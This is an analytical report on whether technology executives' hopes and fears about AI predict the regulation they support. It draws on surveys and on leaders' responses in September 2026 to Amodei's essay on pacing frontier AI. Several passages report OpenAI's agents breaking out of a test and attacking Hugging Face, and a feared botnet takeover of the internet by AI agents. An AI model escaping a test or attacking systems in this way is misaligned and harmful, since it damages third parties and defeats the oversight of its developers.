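# Do technology executives' hopes and fears about AI predict the regulation they want?

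## Who the executives are and what is being compared

Technology leaders disagree publicly about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) may become and how far governments should regulate it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the leaders who asked Washington for more oversight in September 2026. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* quotes an opposing view from David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's chief adviser on AI. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Sacks declared that the forecasts of doom had been wrong.

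The two positions suggest that executives who fear AI want regulation and those who don't fear it want to be left alone. But this pattern could easily fail, because an executive might expect both great benefits and great danger, or might fear AI and also distrust the government that would have to control it. So we need evidence to tell whether an executive's optimism or concern about AI predicts which government rules that executive will support.

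### Which executives count

In this report, a technology executive is a founder, chief executive or senior officer of a technology company, or a leading partner of a firm that invests in such companies. The definition excludes researchers, including senior ones at AI companies, and board members who do not run the business. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, is a borderline case. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying there is a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. He was speaking in a personal capacity, and his estimate does not show what OpenAI's management believes.

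Executives' businesses differ in how a rule on AI would affect them, and five groups cover most of the people in the debate:

- Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models.
- Chip makers, Nvidia above all, sell the processors on which others train and run those models.
- Large platforms, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, build AI into products with very many users, and several of them also rent out computing power.
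- Venture investors hold stakes in many young companies at the same time. Sacks belongs here by background, as does Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who became a senior White House adviser on AI.
- Companies that only buy AI use other firms' models in their own products or offices. The head of a software company that builds on a purchased model is a technology executive. The head of a bank that does the same is a business leader in the general sense, and surveys of business leaders include many such people.

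The groups overlap. Google owns a frontier laboratory and also runs a large platform, and Meta trains its own models. People also move between groups and out of them. Sacks, for example, made his remark as a government adviser, so it may reflect the administration's position as much as an investor's judgment.

### Optimism and concern as separate scales

In this report, optimism means expecting AI to bring large benefits, and concern means believing it may do serious harm. Although everyday talk of "optimists" and "doomers" treats the two as opposites, there is evidence that more of one doesn't have to mean less of the other. The best of it comes from studies of AI researchers, not executives.

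Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They ran the survey in autumn 2023 for AI Impacts, a research project that has polled the field since 2016, so the results are now dated. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate the probabilities of various long-run effects on humanity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports an earlier use of the same question, lists the five categories as extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the last. The five probabilities must add up to 100%. Someone who answered 40, 30, 15, 5 and 10 would think a good outcome much more likely than a bad one (70% against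 15%) but still see a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

Many researchers gave answers of this kind. Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts wrote that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together", which slightly overstates the result, since just over half of the net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

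In the whole sample, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more. Among net optimists the figure was 48%, which implies about 78% among the other respondents. These percentages suggest that more optimistic people tend to be less concerned, but that a person's answer on one scale doesn't reliably predict their answer on the other. Part of the relationship comes from the format of the question, because anyone who puts 90% on extinction has only 10% left for all other outcomes.

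AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the series as asking how good or bad the consequences of AI may be, so the new edition probably kept the question on outcomes. But Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed press account of the results, gives no new share of net optimists, so the 48% figure is best treated as a finding about 2023 only.

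Portfolio reports two other results that bear on the link between concern and policy. Researchers' median estimate of the probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion, since people tend to answer in round numbers and the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current speed and 34% a faster one. The share choosing a slower pace was almost the same as the 34.7% that Grace and colleagues had found a year earlier, although support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5% to 9%. Still, researchers as a group became more worried without becoming noticeably keener to slow down. The question on pace does not mention governments or laws, so it is only loosely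 related to regulation.

A more recent poll had a similar result, but it is too small to be strong evidence. The outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Because these figures total more than 100%, at least about 12% of respondents must have held both views.

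It is unclear how common the mixture is among executives. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the AI Impacts survey thinks it probably under-represents even the researchers closest to them, the staff at frontier AI companies. These companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

### A ladder of regulatory preference

"Supporting regulation" can mean very different things. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll in which 83% of Americans favoured "regulating or slowing" AI development, a category that includes both people who would be content with a reporting duty and people who want the work to slow down. It is more useful to identify the strictest government rule on AI that a person supports and place it on a scale. The examples below of voluntary commitments, disclosure and audits come from Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*,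 a newsletter's account of American policy in June 2026.

| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. No new law | Congress declines to impose rules on AI development, as it had up to September 2026. |
| 2. Reliance on existing liability | A person whom an AI product has harmed sues its maker under ordinary negligence law. |
| 3. Voluntary commitments | Companies may let the government evaluate their frontier models early, under an order that President Trump signed. |
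| 4. Compulsory disclosure | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige frontier developers to publish safety information. |
| 5. Compulsory outside audits | Illinois's SB 315 has auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. |
| 6. Approval before release | A regulator must clear a model before its maker may sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. |
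| 7. Compulsory slowdown or ban | A law or treaty forbids the training of models above a set level of capability. |

The two lowest rungs are easy to confuse. An executive who opposes every new AI law may still accept that a company should pay for the damage it causes, and may think the courts are a sufficient check. That position on regulation is different from wanting no legal consequences at all.

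A rung records the type of rule but little about its strength. Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether the company has kept its own promises. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would also have the auditor judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks. The newsletter Transformer found nothing in the draft that could force a company to follow the auditor's advice, although an aide to Trahan told the newsletter that the final bill would. Two executives could therefore both support "compulsory audits" when one means a formality and the other means something close to a veto.

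The same bill shows why a person's place on the ladder can depend on the level of government. Along with its audits, it included a three-year federal preemption (override) of state laws on the development of AI models. An executive who endorsed the bill would be on the fifth rung for federal regulation and, for those three years, on the first for state regulation in places such as California or New York. The endorsement would not show whether the audits or the preemption attracted the executive.

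In June 2026, Anthropic called for making it possible to slow or temporarily halt work on the most capable models, Transformer reported. A company can want that option to exist without supporting its use now, so the call by itself does not put Anthropic's leaders on the seventh rung. People who support a high rung also don't necessarily support every rung below it, since someone who wants a ban may consider audits a waste of time.

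### Survey answers, public statements and conduct

Surveys put the same question to many people and usually let them answer anonymously, so executives don't have to follow the company line. But the wording can change the result. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be the more likely event. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about something else day to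 day.

The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the first of those questions, slightly changed, to the audience of a Harvard event on existential risk from AI. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and the paper lists self-selection among the likely reasons. Expert surveys have a milder form of the same problem, since only 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* found critics among those who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company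 Hugging Face, doesn't answer e-mails from strangers asking her to do extra work, and she suspected that busy, senior people were missing from the sample. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern is worth at least one survey. Mitchell's suspicion is the more troubling criticism here, because technology executives are especially busy and senior.

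Public statements are dated and attributed to named people, but they are often vaguer than they sound. In mid-2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for the "risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures are good evidence that they were willing to express concern in public. But the statement gives no probability and proposes no law, so it is consistent with every rung of the ladder from the second upwards, and arguably with the first.

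Executives also choose what to say knowing that customers, investors and regulators are listening. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a conference in Berkeley where many sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. One leader of an AI laboratory said there that an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, had substantially increased his concern that laboratories would lose control. Without his name, nobody can compare the remark with what he says on the record. Executives might also exaggerate their fears in public, if talk of danger makes a product seem powerful. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher who appears in a series of video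 interviews about AI risk, told viewers to be suspicious of her on this point because a laboratory pays her.

Conduct covers what executives and their companies do when something is at stake, such as which bills they back or fight, how much money they give, and what access they grant to outsiders. It deserves more weight than talk because it usually requires them to give something up. But much of it happens out of sight, and the visible part can mislead. In 2026, Anthropic let four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend 11 weeks at the company studying how fast its work was accelerating. Its executives thus appeared to accept outside scrutiny that no law required. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors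 speed up their own research. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide could have given the same explanation. Anthropic also decides whether to grant this kind of access, so granting it is weak evidence that its executives would accept a compulsory audit whose terms they could not set.

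## What surveys of business leaders show, and what they cannot show

Polls of business leaders tend to find that most are hopeful about AI and that most want governments to regulate it. So leaders often hold both views, at least outside the companies that build the models. But the polls usually report the two results separately, so they don't show whether the most hopeful leaders are the least keen on regulation. The polls also include few technology executives.

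### Surveys from 2019 to 2024

Security Magazine's *Most CEOs and Business Leaders Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers one of the earlier surveys, by the consulting firm EY. It reports that 85% of the American chief executives and business leaders surveyed were AI optimists, and that 71% favoured uniform global regulation of AI. The article gives no sample size or breakdown by industry, and it omits the question wording, so it is unclear what made someone an optimist. The result on regulation is also ambiguous, because the head of a multinational might prefer one set of global rules to many national ones without wanting more regulation overall. The survey came out more than three years before ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest.

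KPMG, which sells consulting services, surveyed 751 American business decision-makers. An undated notice, Digital Watch's *US businesses support AI regulation, survey finds*, puts support for government involvement in regulating AI at 91% among respondents whose companies had AI working at scale, and at 75% among those with high knowledge of AI. It describes these as the groups with the most support but gives no figures for other respondents. Companies that use AI heavily presumably expect to gain from it, so the result suggests that people can be hopeful about AI without opposing regulation. The result could also reflect company size, since heavy users of AI are probably larger on average and large companies can more easily afford to comply with new rules.

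A much-quoted result on extinction comes from the Yale CEO Summit of June 2023, a virtual event that the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld ran for invited chief executives. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 119 of them answered the poll. Of these, 34% said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 8% said within five, which together make the headline's 42%, or about 50 people. The other 58% said that it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The poll covered whether AI could destroy humanity but not how likely that was, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully have been among the 42%. None of the answers Egan lists fit a chief executive who thought the danger was real but more than ten years away.

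The summit's organisers also asked whether people were overstating the potential catastrophe, and 58% said no. If all 119 respondents answered both questions, at least 16% said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe was not overstated (58% plus 58% is 116%). These respondents, who may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, count as unconcerned on one question and concerned on the other. The poll also supports treating optimism and concern as separate scales. Since 87% said that the opportunity of AI was not overstated, at least 29% of the sample said this and also believed that AI could destroy humanity, which is more than two-thirds of the group with that worry.

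Press accounts of the poll mention no question on regulation. Egan reports that Sonnenfeld divides business leaders into five camps, two of which want some kind of crackdown on AI, but this division was Sonnenfeld's own impression of the debate. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, contrasts the poll with the views of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and also rejected regulation meant to stall AI development. We know both his belief and his policy view, but he is one person, and as a researcher he falls outside the definition of a technology executive. The poll included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola and some technology companies, such as Xerox and Zoom, but none of the companies Egan names is a frontier laboratory.

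*Center for Global Business Survey of U.S. Business Executives Assesses AI Impact* (2024), from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports what 885 executives and middle managers at for-profit companies thought of specific rules. About 75% strongly or somewhat supported a legal duty to be transparent about AI use and data collection. A similar share supported compulsory outside audits for algorithmic bias, and about 72% supported a duty to explain automated decisions. The transparency duty is on the fourth rung of the ladder of regulatory preference, and the audits are on the fifth. But audits for bias are very different from audits for catastrophic risks, and someone could easily want only the bias audits.

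A grant from the US Department of Education helped to pay for the work, so the survey was less commercially motivated than those by EY and KPMG. However, *AI Is Moving Fast; AI Regulation Needs to Catch Up*, by the survey's designer, Prasad, uses the results to argue for federal regulation. The sample's eight main sectors included information technology, telecommunications, hospitality and retail, and Prasad found that attitudes to AI and its regulation were similar across sectors. This is weak evidence that managers in technology companies think like managers elsewhere, but we can learn little from it about the people who run those companies.

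The Maryland survey did link a worry to a policy view in the same respondents. People who were concerned about AI taking jobs, and people with high trust in government, were more likely to support restrictions on exporting key AI technologies. Almost 60% of the whole sample supported such restrictions. The business school's summary reports no similar result for the transparency, explanation and audit rules, and export restrictions are a poor proxy for those rules because they limit foreign sales without regulating a company's conduct at home. The worry is also narrow, because someone can fear for their career without expecting AI to endanger the public. About 20% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on career prospects over five years.

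### The Just Capital surveys of 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from Just Capital, an American organisation that polls the public on how companies should behave and ranks companies based on the answers. It surveyed business leaders in autumn 2025 and January 2026, and its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) compares the two waves. The January sample had 103 leaders, of whom 84 were in the top layer of management and 19 were board members or senior executives. All worked for organisations with at least 500 employees and made strategic decisions about how to adopt AI. The report doesn't give the number who came from technology companies, but leaders selected this way were probably mostly buyers of AI.

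In January, 90% of these leaders expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, down from 93% in the autumn. In answer to a new question, 78% said AI should get more regulatory oversight than social media. Just Capital surveyed 100 institutional investors at the same time, and their answers were almost the same (94% and 79%). Among 1,000 members of the public, smaller shares expected a net positive effect (66%) and wanted more oversight (59%).

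Investors and executives, the two more optimistic groups, were also keener on oversight than the public. Optimism may not be the reason, since these groups differ from the public in many other ways. A pattern between groups can also disappear or reverse among the individuals within each group. In addition, Just Capital's public sample left out the roughly 28% of adults who neither use AI nor have any interest in it.

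Just Capital interprets the answers as a "strong appetite for oversight", which seems to overstate them. Social media companies grew up under few rules, so a leader who wanted only a duty to publish safety information could have chosen "more oversight". Other answers suggest that leaders may be less supportive of measures that would obviously cost companies money. While 74% of the leaders agreed that companies should pay the full electricity costs of AI infrastructure, only 53% agreed that they should pay local taxes without special breaks, compared with 78% of the public.

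In January, 52% of the leaders were highly concerned about safety and security, meaning accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, up from 46% in the autumn. At least 42% of the sample must therefore have been both highly concerned and optimistic overall. They ranked misinformation and malicious use as the top threats. Loss of control over AI ranked lower than it had in the autumn, and Just Capital suggests that people may have become more realistic about near-term risks. But it had also added four threats to the January list, including "erosion of human oversight", which overlaps with loss of control. The longer list could explain the fall even if opinions had not changed.

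### What separate totals leave open

Two separate totals are little evidence of how the answers are linked, and EY's figures illustrate this. Optimists made up 85% of the sample and supporters of global regulation 71%. If the same people answered both questions, between 56% and 71% of the sample were optimists who favoured regulation. The overlap must be at least 56% because the two groups add up to 156% of the sample, and it cannot exceed 71% because only 71% supported regulation.

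Dividing these limits by 85% shows that between 66% and 84% of the optimists supported regulation. Support among the other 15% of the sample could have been anywhere from zero, if the overlap was 71%, to unanimous, if the overlap was 56% and they supplied the remaining 15 points of support.

If optimists were as likely as everyone else to favour regulation, 71% of them would have favoured it, and about 60% of the sample would have been both optimistic and in favour of regulation. A larger overlap would mean that optimists were more likely than the others to favour regulation, and a smaller one that they were less likely. The totals are consistent with any correlation between the two yes-or-no answers from −0.27 to +0.66, so they don't show whether the link is positive or negative.

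The totals show that at least about two-thirds of the optimists favoured global regulation, so optimism did not generally turn these leaders against it.

The same calculation works for Just Capital's leaders, whose concern can also take the place of optimism:

| Survey | Belief | Support for regulation | Possible support among those who hold the belief | Possible support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
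| EY, 2019 | 85% AI optimists | 71% | 66% to 84% | 0% to 100% |
| Just Capital, January 2026 | 90% expect a net positive effect | 78% | 76% to 87% | 0% to 100% |
| Just Capital, January 2026 | 52% highly concerned about safety and security | 78% | 58% to 100% | 54% to 100% |

In each row, the highest figure in one column goes with the lowest in the other. More oversight may have been wanted by all of the highly concerned leaders and only 54% of the others, or by 58% of the highly concerned leaders and all of the others.

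Just Capital could find out which is closer to the truth by comparing each leader's answers. This would be worthwhile for concern, since the sample divides almost evenly, but of little use for optimism, because only about ten of the 103 leaders did not expect a net positive effect. A percentage based on ten people has a margin of error of around 30 points.

### Studies that measured both views in the same people

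The ideal evidence would be a survey that asked technology executives about both AI risk and AI regulation and compared each person's two answers. David Broockman and co-authors have surveyed technology founders about their politics more broadly, and Severin Field has surveyed AI experts. Most of the studies below cover the general public, and one covers local politicians.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. A regression then estimated how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rating when the others stay the same. These are its main results on attitudes and knowledge:

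| Characteristic | Compared with | Difference in rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High perceived risk | Low perceived risk | +0.634 | 0.074 |
| Neutral on risk | Low perceived risk | −0.212 | 0.071 |
| High knowledge of AI | Low knowledge | +0.257 | 0.047 |
| Left-wing | Centre | +0.088 | 0.058 |
| Right-wing | Centre | −0.044 | 0.068 |
| High trust in technology firms | Low trust | +0.133 | 0.080 |
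| High trust in government | Low trust | +0.123 | 0.079 |

The first row means that people who saw AI as a risk rated the need for regulation about 0.63 points higher than similar people who saw it as an opportunity. This difference is moderate, at roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about as large as the gap between people with high and low incomes.

Researchers usually treat a difference as distinguishable from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Perceived risk and knowledge meet this threshold, but ideology and both kinds of trust do not. The published table marks trust in technology firms as significant, but the difference is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the article's text correctly describes the association as not significant.

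Support for regulation did not rise steadily with perceived risk, and people in the neutral group wanted it less than people who saw AI as an opportunity. The question's wording may explain this. Lundgren and Tallberg used a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so anyone who expected a lot of both opportunity and risk had to choose a point near the middle. Many executives might belong there. But the middle also attracts people who have no opinion or aren't reading carefully, and about 39% of respondents failed an attention check. If such people chose the middle for both questions, they would have lowered the neutral group's support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also did not preregister this regression, so it deserves a little less confidence than their main experiment.

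In the experiment, respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. A proposal might aim at people's safety or at innovation, have governments or technology firms write the rules, and apply nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This preference was much stronger among those who saw AI as a risk, but perceived risk had less effect on who they wanted to write the rules. Trust seemed to matter more for that choice, because people who highly trusted government favoured government authority more strongly, while people who highly trusted technology firms favoured it less. Executives, too, may agree that AI should be safe but disagree about whether government or companies should be responsible for safety.

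In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that concern also predicts support for much stricter measures, using a representative survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. The survey measured support for campaigns and regulation to slow AI development, and separately for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. Perceived risk was the average of four answers, one about human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to other Americans and to future generations. With demographics, exposure to AI and trust held constant, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans.

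These effects are large, but the survey's format may have inflated them. All four statements about risk and all three about bans were worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have scored high on both. One of the statements about slowing AI was worded in the opposite direction, and the effect there was somewhat smaller. Bullock and colleagues tested statistically for this type of problem and found no strong sign of it, although they acknowledge that the test isn't conclusive.

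Their results on trust seem to differ from those of Lundgren and Tallberg. At equal levels of perceived risk, people who trusted government more were more supportive of slowing AI and of bans, while people who trusted AI technologies more were less supportive of both. Trust in AI companies reduced support for slowing AI but had no clear effect on support for bans. The two studies may differ because they asked people to support different things. People who trust technology firms can easily agree that AI "requires regulation", but would find it harder to support banning the firms' most ambitious projects.

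The result on trust in government also depends on how Bullock and colleagues measured it. Two of their three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the measure partly reflects a belief that regulation would work. On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. The positive effect appeared only in comparisons between people with similar trust in companies and in AI. People who trust governments also tend to trust companies, and the two kinds of trust have opposite effects on support for slowing AI.

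Concern can also fail to predict support for regulation because nearly everyone supports it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews that the German government commissioned in June 2023 with 1,506 people. About 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those that directly depend on it. In their network, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable affects opinions on whether the European Union's rules on AI are strict enough, and these opinions affect support for legal requirements.

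Fear that AI might become uncontrollable made a considerable difference to how strict people wanted the rules to be, but almost none to whether they supported legal requirements. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Among people who found the rules too weak, 93% supported legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who found them too strict. If we multiply these probabilities through, including those for people who called the rules appropriate or didn't know, support for legal requirements comes to about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful.

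Cremaschi and colleagues describe the first step as stronger than this, reporting that fear of losing control explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions on the European rules. But their own probabilities imply that it explains only about 9% of the variation in whether people call the rules too weak, so the 87.7% probably refers to variation in the model's predictions rather than in people's answers. About 77% of the respondents had never heard of the rules, so many were probably expressing a general feeling about AI rather than judging the law.

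*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more likely to agree that the government should regulate AI, by 32 percentage points in 2022 and 16 in 2023. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore still disagree about regulation because of their political views.

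It isn't clear why party had such a large effect among the officials when ideology had none in the seven-country study. The officials were asked about regulation "by the government", while Lundgren and Tallberg's general question did not specify who would regulate. The seven-country study also averaged over very different political systems. It measured ideology with three questions on the economy and the role of the state, which may miss what divides the American parties.

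Support for regulation among the officials rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves, and the share who expected AI's overall long-run effect to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. These figures cannot establish that growing concern produced the growing support. Hatz and colleagues drew a new sample each year, so they could not track whether the same individuals changed both views, and ChatGPT, which was released between the waves, could have influenced each view separately.

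### Why these results may not apply to executives

The studies of the public suggest that people who are concerned about AI usually support stricter rules. This link may be weaker among technology executives, or take another form, for several reasons.

Executives vary less than the public on some of the things the studies measured. Lundgren and Tallberg counted people as knowledgeable if they answered three factual questions correctly, one of which was to identify Anthropic as an AI company. Only 23% of the public did, but almost any technology executive would. The measure may help predict a voter's opinion, but it could not explain why the heads of two AI companies disagree. Similarly, comparing people who see AI mainly as a risk with people who see it mainly as an opportunity requires enough of each. If technology executives are as optimistic as the business leaders in Just Capital's survey,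 very few of them would see AI mainly as a risk.

Rules on AI also cost executives more than the public. A slowdown would have little immediate cost for most people, but it could cost the head of a frontier laboratory much of the company's revenue. This might reduce support among all executives by the same amount, in which case the more worried ones would still want stricter rules than the others. Or it might make their level of concern nearly irrelevant to the rules they want. Surveys of people who don't bear the cost can't show which is true.

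In the public surveys, the group closest to executives is the one Lundgren and Tallberg call elites, 1,632 people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker than that of 6,446 people with none of these three characteristics, but their preference for government over company authority was 8.6 points stronger. Managers and professionals may therefore be less cautious than other people about AI and more willing to let the government write the rules. Still, these elites are only distantly comparable to technology executives, since most of them presumably have no stake in an AI company.

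Trust is also likely to work differently for executives than for the public. In Bullock and colleagues' data, people who trusted AI companies supported slowing AI less than equally worried people who did not trust them. An AI company's executive knows more about the company than any member of the public does, and also has strong reasons to think well of it. Such an executive could be very worried about AI in general, trust their own company to handle it safely, and see little need for a law that binds the company.

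## Where named executives stood in September 2026

In September 2026, many of the best-known technology executives said publicly what they wanted done about AI, which gives us evidence about individuals that surveys can't. Most were reacting to an essay by Dario Amodei. Several had also spoken about AI's dangers and benefits in earlier years, so we can compare what they believed with the rules they supported.

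### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve AI models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

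His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier laboratory gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents and helps to assess both finished models and the training process. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
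2. Coordination among democracies: laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected legal obstacles to some of these agreements and thought they would need government support.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

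A law requiring embedded evaluators would be on the fifth rung of the ladder of regulatory preference, and a legal limit on the rate of progress would be on the seventh. But Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because laws take time to pass. An executive could therefore praise the essay while supporting only its voluntary parts.

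Amodei had already gone further in June, when he called for compulsory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That puts him on the sixth rung. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency rules, which are on the fourth.

Amodei's stated estimate of the danger barely changed during this climb. In October 2023, he gave a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to Lovely's collection of executives' remarks on existential risk. In 2025, he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He had said in November 2024 that "the last thing we wanna do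 is slow down".

Amodei's September essay suggests why he changed his mind. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He thought current models were well worth studying, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. So the policy he favored seems to have depended more on what he thought a delay could achieve, and how soon he expected the danger to arrive, than on how likely he thought disaster was overall.

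In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in his essay. The statement had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July.

### Support and opposition

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. TimesLIVE reports that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access and regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman called for US regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing at about the same time. Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk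 fully endorsed Amodei's plan, and that Musk named no policy.

Demis Hassabis, who had recently moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind and become Alphabet's chief scientist, said the essay pointed to the right path but the details needed work. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, posted a longer reply on 13 September, which The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026) quotes. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and let both closed and open-source models thrive. Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’* adds his condition that a few organisations must not control the process. Neither man asked for a new law in these remarks.

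The opponents mostly accepted that companies should sometimes slow down, but objected to anyone else forcing them to. At a conference that month, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Mint reports that he told companies to "run as fast as you can" but to stop if a product seemed out of control. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he sees safety as a matter of engineering rather than law. He told CBS News that courts should first apply existing liability and cybersecurity laws, and warned against letting a "doomsday narrative" free companies from those laws.

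Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument on 15 September. He thought each laboratory already had reason enough to move at a safe speed, because customers will avoid AI agents that don't follow their instructions and companies are liable for harm. He gave the example of Meta delaying its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Zuckerberg also called independent evaluators "industry best practice", so he and Amodei disagree more about whether outside scrutiny should be compulsory than about its value.

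A company's voluntary delay is only modest evidence for Zuckerberg's view. It shows that commercial incentives can make a company cautious when it sees a problem, but they might not if the company misses the problem or a competitor is about to overtake it.

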